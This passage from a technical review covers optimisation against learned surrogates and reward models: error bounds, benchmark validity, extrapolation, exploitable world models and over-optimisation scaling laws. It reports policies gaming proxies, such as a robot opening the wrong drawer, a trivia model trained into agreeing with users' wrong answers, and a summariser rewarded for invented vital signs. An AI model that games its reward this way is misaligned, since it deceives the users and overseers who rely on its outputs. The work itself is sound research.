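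In the example with 1% bad answers, suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the test answers come from the starting policy. The optimal policy for the reward model multiplies the odds of a bad answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so 99.6% of that policy's answers are bad. $C$ is then $0.996/0.01$, or about 100, and the variance of the error is 0.0396. The theorem limits the penalised regret to 19.7, and the actual value is 1.45. The bound is loose, but it correctly shows that an error variance of 0.04 is too large to be safe. To guarantee a penalised regret below 0.1 with the same $C$ and $\beta$, the variance would have to be below 0.0002.

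A test with equal numbers of good and bad answers would reduce $C$ to 2. The mean squared error on that test would be 2 instead of 0.04, which would clearly show that the reward model is inaccurate.

Optimisers without a KL penalty also need data with good coverage. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives bounds for two such optimisers. The bound for an optimiser that uses the surrogate's estimates unadjusted requires the data to cover all the candidate policies, but the bound for one that is pessimistic about uncertain estimates only requires them to cover the best policy.

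More data of the same kind may not solve the problem. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies a reward model that has the correct form. As the number of comparisons grows, the model's error shrinks to zero when each difference between answers is weighted by how much information the data contain about it. Yet in an example with four possible answers, choosing the one with the highest estimated reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons. An answer that rarely appears in the data can be badly misjudged with little effect on the weighted error.

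### Benchmark scores and the results of training

Developers usually test reward models on fixed sets of answers and count how often the model scores the better answer higher. This accuracy predicts the result of optimisation better for some optimisers than for others.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, on most of which the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. They also used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. A reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its choices. However, best-of-16 is mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of at most 1.84, and it selects only among answers that the unchanged policy produces.

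Benchmark scores were more weakly related to policy quality in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained a policy with each of 17 reward models, and the benchmark helped identify the poor ones. But reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 could produce similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because they were built from a different language model than the policy or trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for good results.

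*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points to one likely reason. During training, the reward model scores only answers from the current policy, while benchmark answers usually come from other models. Its accuracy on the benchmark may therefore differ from its accuracy on the answers it scores during training.

A reward model's accuracy can predict the gain in true reward poorly even when it is measured on the training prompts, so different prompts can't be the whole explanation. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and measured the reward models' accuracy on the prompts used for that training. They used a separate reward model's scores as the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative.

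Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but some affect training more than others. In reinforcement learning, an answer generally becomes more common only if it scores above the policy's current average. If the reward model ranks a bad answer above a good one but scores the bad one below that average, the mistake usually does little harm. Shang and colleagues therefore tested a "harm-aware" accuracy that ignores such mistakes. It usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the results also stayed below 0.4.

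Some errors in a reward model help the policy find the best answer. In one simulation, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8 and all the others have −1. Suppose the policy starts out producing the mediocre answer much more often than the best one. If it is trained on the true rewards, it first learns to produce the mediocre answer almost every time, and its progress towards the best answer then stalls. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1 would do worse on an accuracy test, but it leads the policy to the best answer sooner.

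### The wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues show that a model with a good overall score can still make one harmful kind of error. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates from eight camera frames whether the robot has completed its task. The simulator recorded which drawer had actually opened.

Before training, Robometer seemed to distinguish success from failure well. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time (an AUROC of 0.85). Training with Robometer then raised the robot's success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%. But the share of attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead of completing the task also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When Luo and colleagues trained on the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose by 13.9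 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

If success is the true objective, this is not over-optimisation, because success increased. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have seen nothing wrong.

The 85% figure is misleading because most failures were easy to recognise. Of the 424 failures before training, 72 involved the wrong drawer, and in most of the other 352 the robot made little progress. Successes outscored these other failures 91.4% of the time but outscored wrong-drawer failures only 53.9% of the time, which is barely better than chance. The overall figure is the weighted average:

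$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424}\times 0.914 = 0.850$$

Ranking successes slightly above wrong-drawer failures did not prevent the damage. Under a KL penalty, the first small amount of optimisation makes a type of outcome more common if its average score is above the average for all outcomes. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 across all attempts. As expected, both types became more common at nearly the same relative rate.

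The effect carried over to a physical robot. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8.3% of 120 trials of the initial policy. The rate rose to 24.2% after training with Robometer in simulation, compared with 10.0% after training on task completion.

### Tests that reflect what the optimiser will do

Luo and colleagues turned their explanation into a test that developers can run before training. They let the initial policy attempt the task, label each result as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score every attempt with the reward model. The test predicts trouble if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the outcomes they could replace. For the drawers, the comparison is with all outcomes, because a wrong-drawer failure can replace any of them.

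In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block but sometimes stacked a decoy instead. The initial policy chose between the cubes by position, so the wrong stack competed only with the correct one. In one arrangement of the cubes, wrong stacks averaged a score of 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. The test predicted that training would make wrong stacks more common, and their share rose from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, it predicted no increase, and the share fell from 18% to zero.

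The prediction was right in all nine training studies, and seven of the predictions were made before training. The test took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. However, the nine studies cover only two tasks, and the developer has to know which kind of failure to look for. A developer who had not thought of the wrong drawer would have grouped those attempts with the other failures and seen only an average that looked reassuring.

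Testing on answers that optimisation makes common requires less foresight. Dandapanthula and colleagues demonstrate this with a language model that answers trivia questions after the user has suggested a wrong answer. The model initially agreed with the user on 3.1% of the questions. Optimising it against an AI judge that rewarded agreement raised the error rate to 37.7%.

The experiment then compared two ways to choose which answers to check. Each checked answer's true score replaced the judge's score. After 256 checks on answers drawn from the original model, optimisation still produced an error rate above 33%, because 97% of the checked answers were correct and the judge had not overrated them. The other method starts from the policy that optimisation against the judge would produce, and gives extra weight to answers that are rare under that policy. Half of the answers it selected were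 wrong, and after 256 checks optimisation produced an error rate of 2.1%.

Each question in this comparison had only two possible answers, so Dandapanthula and colleagues could compute the optimised policy exactly. They also tested the method on summaries of medical consultations, where the judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. They checked only eight notes and used them to revise the judge's instructions. When the eight came from the original model, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. When they came from the other method, the share fell to 1.0%. Another AI model supplied the "true" ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether doctors would agree with them.

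For an engineering surrogate, the equivalent test is to run the search and simulate the designs it finds. The error on those designs can be much larger than the validation error, as it was for Yang and colleagues' airfoils. Even if the predictions for those designs are accurate, the search may have missed a better design because the surrogate wrongly rated it as poor.

An engineer needs a problem with a known optimum to detect when a surrogate misses it. Dake and colleagues propose their plant as such a benchmark and say that a surrogate should find its optimum before anyone considers using the method on a real plant. A method that fails on this simple, noise-free problem is unlikely to be reliable on a harder one. Passing is weaker evidence of how the method will perform on a real plant, which may have unmeasured disturbances, less varied data and a different balance of costs.

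## Searching beyond the training data

Dake and colleagues searched only within the range of the data. Many searches have no such limit. Outside that range, the data no longer constrain the surrogate, so its predictions depend on the type of model and on how training happened to extend it. The error in these predictions, known as extrapolation error, can grow without bound as the search moves further from the data.

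### Past the edge of the data

Suppose the true objective is

$$f(x) = -x + e^{x-5}$$

It falls at first, reaches its minimum of −4 at $x = 5$ and then rises steeply. An engineer has plenty of data for $x$ between 0 and 2, where the exponential term never exceeds 0.05. A least-squares fit to those data gives the line

$$\hat f(x) = 0.001 - 0.980x$$

Within the interval, this line's typical error is 0.003 and its largest is 0.008, while $f$ changes by almost 2, so the line is an excellent surrogate by any ordinary test.

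| $x$ | Surrogate | True objective | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.98 | −0.98 | 0.003 |
| 2 (edge of the data) | −1.96 | −1.95 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −3.92 | −3.63 | −0.29 |
| 5 | −4.90 | −4.00 | −0.90 |
| 6 | −5.88 | −3.28 | −2.60 |
| 7 | −6.86 | 0.39 | −7.25 |
| 8 | −7.84 | 12.09 | −19.92 |

As in the earlier example of extremal Goodhart, the search follows the line to the limit the engineer has set. If that limit is 8, the search returns a design with a true value of 12.09, which is worse than anything in the data. The error has no ripples, so it creates no artificial minimum. More test points from the same interval wouldn't help much. For example, changing the exponential term to $e^{x-10}$ would move the true minimum from $x = 5$ to $x = 10$, but would change the objective by less than 0.05 between 0 and 2.

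A neural network could fit the slight curve inside the interval better than a line does, but it might do no better outside. Common networks built from ReLU units compute functions made of linear pieces, so they also continue in a straight line far enough from the data.

An optimiser can easily leave the training data when there are many variables. If an airfoil has 18 design variables and the engineer extends each one's range by 10% at both ends, the search region becomes $1.2^{18}$, or about 27, times as large. About 96% of it then lies outside the original ranges. A design can also be unlike the data when every variable is within its range. If all the thick airfoils in a dataset have blunt noses, a thick airfoil with a sharp nose is a new kind of shape.

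The optimiser moves into such places because good designs are rare in the data. If the dataset already held designs as good as the engineer wanted, there would be little reason to search, so the search is meant to extrapolate to some extent. In the example, staying inside the data would give −1.95 at best, about half the available improvement.

### Optimising from a fixed dataset

Offline model-based optimisation proposes better designs from a fixed dataset, with no new measurements during the search. The usual method, according to *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026), is to fit a surrogate to the dataset, optimise the surrogate, and submit one design or a small batch for final evaluation. The review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025) lists protein engineering and materials discovery among the field's applications.

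In this offline setting, a bad extrapolation stays in place until the search is over, whereas in the kriging loop described earlier it lasts for only one round. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, point out that even small errors in single predictions may accumulate over the many steps of a gradient-based search. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* warns that surrogates trained on squared error typically overestimate the quality of designs unlike the training data.

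It is also hard to know when to stop. Gradient descent on the line above, with a step size of 1, starts from $x = 2$ and reaches 4.94 after three steps, almost exactly the true minimum. After six steps it is at 7.88, where the true value is 9.9. The predicted value improves by 0.96 at every step, so the surrogate's predictions give no reason to stop at the third step rather than the sixth. *SOO-Bench* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this difficulty with a benchmark that measures how stably a method finds solutions better than those in its dataset as the search continues.

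Predicted and true values diverged in an experiment on regulatory DNA sequences, which control how active a gene is. Designers want sequences with a high measured activity, or "fitness" (the true objective is its negative). *Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a surrogate on a random half of a dataset, excluding sequences above the 95th percentile of fitness. A second network, trained on the full dataset, served as the "oracle" that supplied the true scores.

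In a run on yeast sequences, the best surrogate score and the best oracle score rose together for about 80 iterations. The surrogate's score then jumped and kept rising, while the oracle's spiked briefly and declined. This was a single run, but in gradient-based searches on human sequences, oracle scores also rose sharply and then dropped.

The decline didn't cancel the earlier gains. In a harder test, the surrogate learned only from sequences below the 60th percentile, so it had seen no fitness above about 0.40 on a normalised scale. The oracle still scored the top sequences from gradient-based search at 0.59, 0.52 and 0.48 in three human cell lines, so the surrogate had evidently learned something that held beyond its data. The paper calls this result unexpected and doesn't explain it. The oracle is itself a learned model with the same architecture as the surrogate, so the two may share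 errors, and laboratory measurements could show a larger gap.

### The "optimization illusion"

In *HFORD*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) design tiny coils and transformers for millimetre-wave circuits, which are used in 5G phones and car radar. An engineer specifies a target, such as an inductance of 0.3 nanohenries at 50 GHz, and searches for a layout that meets it, using a surrogate in place of a slow electromagnetic simulation.

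If $f$ is the mismatch between a layout's simulated response and the target, the search ends at a layout $\hat x$ with

$$\hat f(\hat x) \approx 0 \quad\text{but}\quad f(\hat x) \gg 0$$

even though the surrogate is accurate on held-back examples. Song and colleagues call this the "optimization illusion". They attribute it to searches that leave the training data, especially near the limits of achievable performance.

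They trace the weakness at those limits to the data. Engineers usually sample layouts evenly across the geometric variables, but most of these layouts give similar, ordinary responses, and few come close to the extremes. A dataset can therefore cover the space of shapes well and still contain very little about the best components.

A surrogate's errors can be hard to see in its predictions. Some surrogates generate a whole curve of performance against frequency from a short code. If the search reaches a code unlike those in training, the curve may still be smooth and plausible but describe a component that nobody could build. In Song and colleagues' illustration, the predicted and simulated curves have nearly the same shape, but the peak has shifted far enough to miss the target.

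The paper describes the failure clearly, but that example is a diagram, and the paper doesn't measure how often the illusion occurs or how large it is. According to the paper, its method eliminates the illusion, and the finished components do agree well with simulation. But the method simulates each design at the end and restarts or adjusts the search if the design fails, so good final agreement doesn't show that the surrogate was right throughout the search.

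### The molecule-design dispute

Drug designers have argued about how much the search contributes to this failure. They train a classifier to predict whether a molecule will act on a chosen protein, then use an optimiser to generate molecules with high scores. *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such molecules also score well on models that the optimiser had not used.

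They split each dataset in half and trained three classifiers:

- an optimisation model, trained on one half, whose score the search maximised;
- a model control, trained on the same half with a different random seed;
- a data control, trained on the other half.

All three models were random forests, collections of decision trees that vote on whether a molecule is active, and the score was the share of trees that voted yes. If a molecule has features that really make it active, all three should give it a high score. Renz and colleagues ran three search algorithms ten times each on data for three proteins. The optimisation score climbed steadily, but the control scores ended below it and sometimes fell during the search. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the study, adds that the gap was larger for the data control than for the model control. Renz and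 colleagues concluded that the searches exploited quirks of one model and its data. They suggested stopping a search when the control scores stop rising.

In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) tested Renz and colleagues' unchecked assumption that the three classifiers would agree on ordinary molecules with high scores. They held back 10% of each dataset, added close chemical variants of those molecules, and found that the classifiers disagreed on them before any search. For the protein EGFR, the molecules that the optimisation model rated highest, at 0.5 to 0.6, scored below 0.2 on the data control. A search that found more molecules like these would therefore show the same gap without exploiting anything new.

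This is unsurprising because the datasets were small. The EGFR data contained 842 molecules, of which only 40 were active, so each half provided about 20 active examples for training.

Langevin and colleagues then calculated the range of control scores expected at each stage of a search, given its optimisation scores and the disagreement on ordinary molecules. The control scores from the searches did not fall below this range. The researchers also built two tasks on which the classifiers agreed from the start, one by pairing similar molecules across the two halves and the other by making the random forests less prone to fit noise. In both tasks, the control scores followed the optimisation score closely.

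This reply seriously weakens the claim that searching caused the gap. The optimiser's curse alone would tend to make a second model score the chosen molecules lower, and it occurs among ordinary molecules too. Renz and colleagues had no baseline to separate the curse from extrapolation.

But the reply doesn't rule out extrapolation, as Langevin and colleagues accept. Their test was lenient because it compared the average score of many molecules with a range meant to contain 95% of individual scores. An average varies much less than individual scores, so it could have dropped noticeably and still been inside the range. On EGFR, the ordinary molecules also had scores only up to about 0.6, so they provide no direct evidence of what should happen above that.

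The two new tasks changed the starting molecules as well as the classifiers. Langevin and colleagues started their searches from the held-back molecules, whereas Renz and colleagues had started from a random selection from a large chemical database. Langevin and colleagues consider their choice correct because starting elsewhere creates a mismatch with the training data. But it also meant their searches began inside the data, where extrapolation error is least likely, so one can't tell how much of the improvement came from better classifiers and how much from the starting point.

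The molecules suggest that some searches did move away from the training data. Even in the new tasks, one algorithm produced structures that chemists would not want in a drug, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur-sulphur bonds. All three classifiers scored such molecules highly. The classifiers used the same type of model and the same description of each molecule, so their agreement is weak evidence that the molecules would work. Neither study made and tested the molecules, so both compare models only with other models.

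Renz and colleagues showed that a high score on the optimised model is a poor predictor of the scores from similar models, and Langevin and colleagues showed that poor data and classifiers could explain most of this discrepancy. A later review, *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design*, is consistent with both findings. It lists exploitation of the scoring function as a risk and says that reliability depends heavily on the data and models behind the score.

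### Learned simulators

In reinforcement learning, extrapolation errors can build up over time. A policy that controls a robot, for example, chooses an action in each state, but trying out actions on the real robot is slow. Developers can instead train a simulator, often called a world model, to predict the next state from the current state and action. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that learn entirely from sequences simulated in this way and scored by a learned reward model. The surrogate is then the whole simulated sequence, and the true objective is minus the total reward in the real environment.

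Each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction, so errors compound. Suppose the simulator misplaces the robot by 0.01 at every step, and the robot's dynamics multiply any existing difference by 1.2. After 20 steps the simulated position is off by

$$0.01 \times \frac{1.2^{20}-1}{0.2} = 1.87$$

compared with 0.2 if the errors had merely added up. By then the simulator may be predicting from a state unlike anything in its data, where its single-step error is no longer 0.01. Timor and colleagues find that their bound on the error in total reward gets tighter when the learned dynamics amplify differences less.

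*RENEW* (2026) describes how a policy can find transitions that the simulator gets wrong and use them to earn high simulated rewards that don't carry over to the real environment. If the simulator wrongly lets a robot pass through the corner of a table, training will favour routes through that corner.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some opportunity of this kind nearly always exists. It calls a simulator exploitable if one policy earns more reward than another in the simulator but less in reality. When the environment has finitely many states and actions and the policies can vary continuously, every simulator is exploitable unless it ranks every pair of policies correctly or, trivially, all policies are equally good. This is because if the simulated and real rewards don't always increase in the same direction as the policy changes, some small change to the policy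 raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds among policies that are close to optimal.

The reversal may be far too small to matter, so the paper also asks when large ones are impossible. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let $\delta$ be the largest amount of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next state. Future rewards count for less by a factor $\gamma$ per step, which gives an effective planning horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The paper derives the longest horizon at which no pair of policies can be reversed by more than $\varepsilon$ in both the simulator and reality. For $\varepsilon = 1$, the most a policy can earn in one step, its formula simplifies to:

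$$H = 1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\delta}}$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ the safe horizon is 11 steps, and with $\delta = 0.0001$ it is 101. Making the simulator a hundred times more accurate extends the safe horizon only about ninefold. The safe horizon is a worst-case guarantee, and many simulators will be safe for longer.

An experiment in *Dream-MPC* (2026) fits the idea that short horizons help. The task, Acrobot Swingup, is to swing a two-part pendulum upright using a motor at the joint between the parts. The controller plans a short sequence of actions in a learned simulator, carries out the beginning of the plan, then replans from the state it actually reaches. Over ten test episodes for each of three training runs, the predicted and actual rewards differed little, so the policy showed no sign of exploiting the simulator. *Dream-MPC* suggests that the short horizon and constant replanning are probably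 responsible. The experiment covers only one task and doesn't test a longer horizon, so it can't confirm that explanation.

### How adversarial examples differ

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. The best-known cases are photographs with changes too small for a person to notice, which make a classifier name the wrong object. The designs in this section can look similar to adversarial examples, since an optimiser has also found an input on which a model is badly wrong.

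An attacker wants the model to be wrong, whereas an engineer wants a good design and gets the error as a side effect. An attacker also stays close to a real input so that the right answer remains the same, which means that any large change in the model's output must be a mistake. A design search may move a long way, and the true objective changes as it does. In the one-variable example, the search went beyond the edge of the data by three times their width, and the design really did improve over the first half of that distance.

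Both use the model's own slopes, so random testing misses them. For example, a linear surrogate might have 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Moving every input up or down at random by 0.01 typically shifts the prediction by about 0.03, but moving each by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the prediction lowers it by 1. If such tiny changes have no effect on the true objective, the whole shift is error, and a search along the gradient finds it in one step.

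*Offline Model-Based Optimization* describes a method that takes 50 gradient steps on the surrogate to create adversarial samples, then uses them to make the surrogate more conservative. An ordinary design search might take the same steps to look for a good design. In the DNA experiments, gradient-based search was expected to end in adversarial examples with poor true scores, as earlier work had predicted, but *Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* reports that most of the resulting sequences were good. How often an unrestricted search produces useful designs instead of adversarial ones seems to depend on the problem, and the paper does not explain what about DNA made the difference.

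## Over-optimisation of learned reward models

In the search for yeast DNA sequences, the surrogate's score kept rising after the oracle's had started to fall. The same can happen when developers optimise a chatbot against a reward model. Researchers have measured how far the optimisation can go before the answers get worse, and how that limit depends on the reward model and its data.

### What counts as over-optimisation

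An optimiser can push harder against a reward model by drawing more answers or by training the policy for longer. Over-optimisation is the regime in which this extra effort still raises the average proxy reward but lowers the average true reward. In terms of minimisation, the surrogate's value falls while the true objective rises. (The formulas below use rewards, as the original papers do, so higher is better.)

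Over-optimisation occurs when further optimisation lowers the true reward, even if the answers are still better than they were at the start. A widening gap between the proxy reward and the true reward isn't enough to show this. Suppose further optimisation raises the proxy reward from 1 to 2 and the true reward from 0.8 to 1.1. The gap has grown from 0.2 to 0.9, but the answers have improved. If the true reward had stayed at 0.8, the extra optimisation would have been wasted but harmless.

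*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines the term in this strict way. Many researchers use it more loosely. For example, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) includes cases in which the true quality merely levels off.

The strict definition also depends on what one measures as the true reward. For example, the success rate did not show the wrong-drawer failures that Luo and colleagues found.

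### The first measurements

To find the peak, researchers need to know the true reward at many levels of optimisation, which would take a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. For each pair of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred, then used these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

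With both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the gold reward rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. If the starting policy's average reward is 0, the gold reward is approximately:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and can vary with the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, $a$ is the rate at which the gold reward rises at first, and $b$ determines how soon the gains turn into losses. The team found both formulas by trying different shapes, not by deriving them from a theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula using results up to $n = 1000$, and it successfully predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the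 start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola, so its peak is easy to find. Its slope is $a - 2bd$, which is zero at

$$d = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad \text{where the gold reward is } \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

For example, if $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2$, where the KL divergence is 4. By the standard formula for best-of-n, this corresponds to about 147 draws.

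| Draws $n$ | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.53 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Every draw after the 147th makes the expected result worse, but the decline is slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. With 60,000 draws, the chosen answer is still much better on average than a single random one.

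For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Gao and colleagues found they could use the same $a$ for proxies of every size, while $b$ got smaller as the proxy got larger. Because the peak depends exponentially on $a/b$, a moderate fall in $b$ moves it a long way. If $b$ falls from a half of $a$ to a third of $a$, the divergence at the peak, $d^2$, rises from 7.4 to 55.

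More data also helped. Proxies of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, then improved steadily as comparisons were added. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times didn't raise it. There was also weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss were equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on.

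Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes and found that size had little effect on over-optimisation. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same.

They suggest that $b$ mainly reflects extremal Goodhart. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy might keep rewarding extra length long after it had stopped improving the answers. This is only an interpretation of the curves, and heavy-tailed errors could also produce a decline.

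The main weakness of the experiment is that the gold model is itself learned. Reward models tend to make correlated errors, so a proxy may agree with the gold model more than it would with people. Gao and colleagues also point out that human labels can differ from what people really want, and their setup can't measure the over-optimisation this causes.

### A limit set by the number of comparisons

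Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. If the reward model learns from $M$ comparisons and the policy has a divergence budget $K$, they find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

They derive this from a simplified model. There is a large collection of possible answers, and the true reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability $p$. Someone chooses $M$ pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The starting policy picks among the relevant answers without any information about their rewards, so its average reward is $\mu$. The optimised policy may use the comparisons in any way it likes, as long as its average divergence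 from the starting policy is at most $K$. Its average gain $\Delta$ over the starting policy then satisfies:

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof has two short parts, one for each term in the minimum. The part about $K$ uses a standard inequality, which holds for any two distributions $P$ and $Q$ and any function $g$:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[g] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) + \log \mathbb{E}_Q\left[e^{g}\right]$$

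Let $P$ describe the optimised policy and $Q$ the starting policy, and let $g$ be $t$ times the chosen answer's reward above $\mu$, for some positive number $t$. Under the starting policy this reward is normal, so the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

$$\Delta \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

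The other part uses the fact that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing an answer that was not compared gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those compared. On average, at most $2pM$ of the compared answers are relevant, and a similar calculation shows that the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

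If $p = 0.01$ and $M = 100{,}000$, the logarithm is 7.6, so the gain can't exceed 3.9 standard deviations however large the budget. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this limit by only 14%, to 4.45.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come close to the bound. Comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers reveals their complete ranking, so 100,000 comparisons are enough to rank 447 answers. When $K$ and $M$ are large, the gain from this scheme is within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the upper bound. The same holds if the comparisons are noisy, though more of them may be needed.

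They advise letting the divergence budget $K$ grow like $\log(pM)$, so ten times as much data justifies an increase of about 2.3 in $K$. For best-of-n, $K$ is close to $\log n - 1$, so this means increasing the number of draws $n$ in proportion to the number of comparisons.

However, the theorem only limits the gain and doesn't explain why the true reward eventually falls. The proxy in the construction is the posterior mean, which is the average true reward given the comparisons. As in the earlier discussion of shrinkage, the average true reward of any policy based on the same data then equals its average proxy reward, so a larger budget can never do harm. Over-optimisation must therefore come from the ways a trained reward model differs from the posterior mean. According to the theory, raising the budget above $\log(pM)$ brings no further gain, but the evidence that it does harm comes from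 experiments.

### Testing the limit

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them into 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these, then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached at any number of answers.

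They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled answers by $\exp(\beta \hat r)$, where $\hat r$ is the proxy reward and a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. This approximates what reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would produce if it worked perfectly. For each setting, they fitted a straight line to the peak gold reward as a function of $\sqrt{\log M}$ and of three alternatives. The table gives the share of the variation that each fit explains ($R^2$) in four of the ten settings:

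| Proxy and labels | Optimiser | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, so the returns to more data diminish quickly. They distinguish much less clearly between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$. With exact labels, statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies but couldn't distinguish it from $\log M$ for the smallest. With noisy labels, in which about a third of the preferences were reversed, $\log M$ fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. The two forms are hard to distinguish because, over this range, $\sqrt{\log M}$ deviates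 from a straight line in $\log M$ by at most about 4% of its total rise.

These fits describe the height of the peak, not its position, so they test the advice about $K$ only indirectly. A developer would also have to find the peak without a gold model.

Theory and experiment match less closely than they appear to from the numbers. In the theory, comparisons give no information about answers outside the dataset, but in the experiment the proxy chose only from new answers, so all of the gain came from its ability to generalise. Aouad and colleagues treat $p$ as a rough measure of this ability, but they don't measure the ability separately. The formula still fitted well even though the gold rewards in the four prompts they examined were somewhat skewed, so it doesn't seem to depend closely on the assumption that rewards are normally distributed.

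Best-of-n and tilting both select from answers that the starting policy has already produced. Neither method trains a policy, and a trained policy could move to answers that the starting policy would almost never give. Aouad and colleagues also did not have people judge the answers. They name policy training and human judgement as directions for future work.

### Training without a separate reward model

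Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It relies on the fact that the optimal policy for a reward $r$ with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives, up to a constant,

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

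DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy to fit people's choices. The policy then acts as its own reward model, so one might hope it has nothing to exploit.

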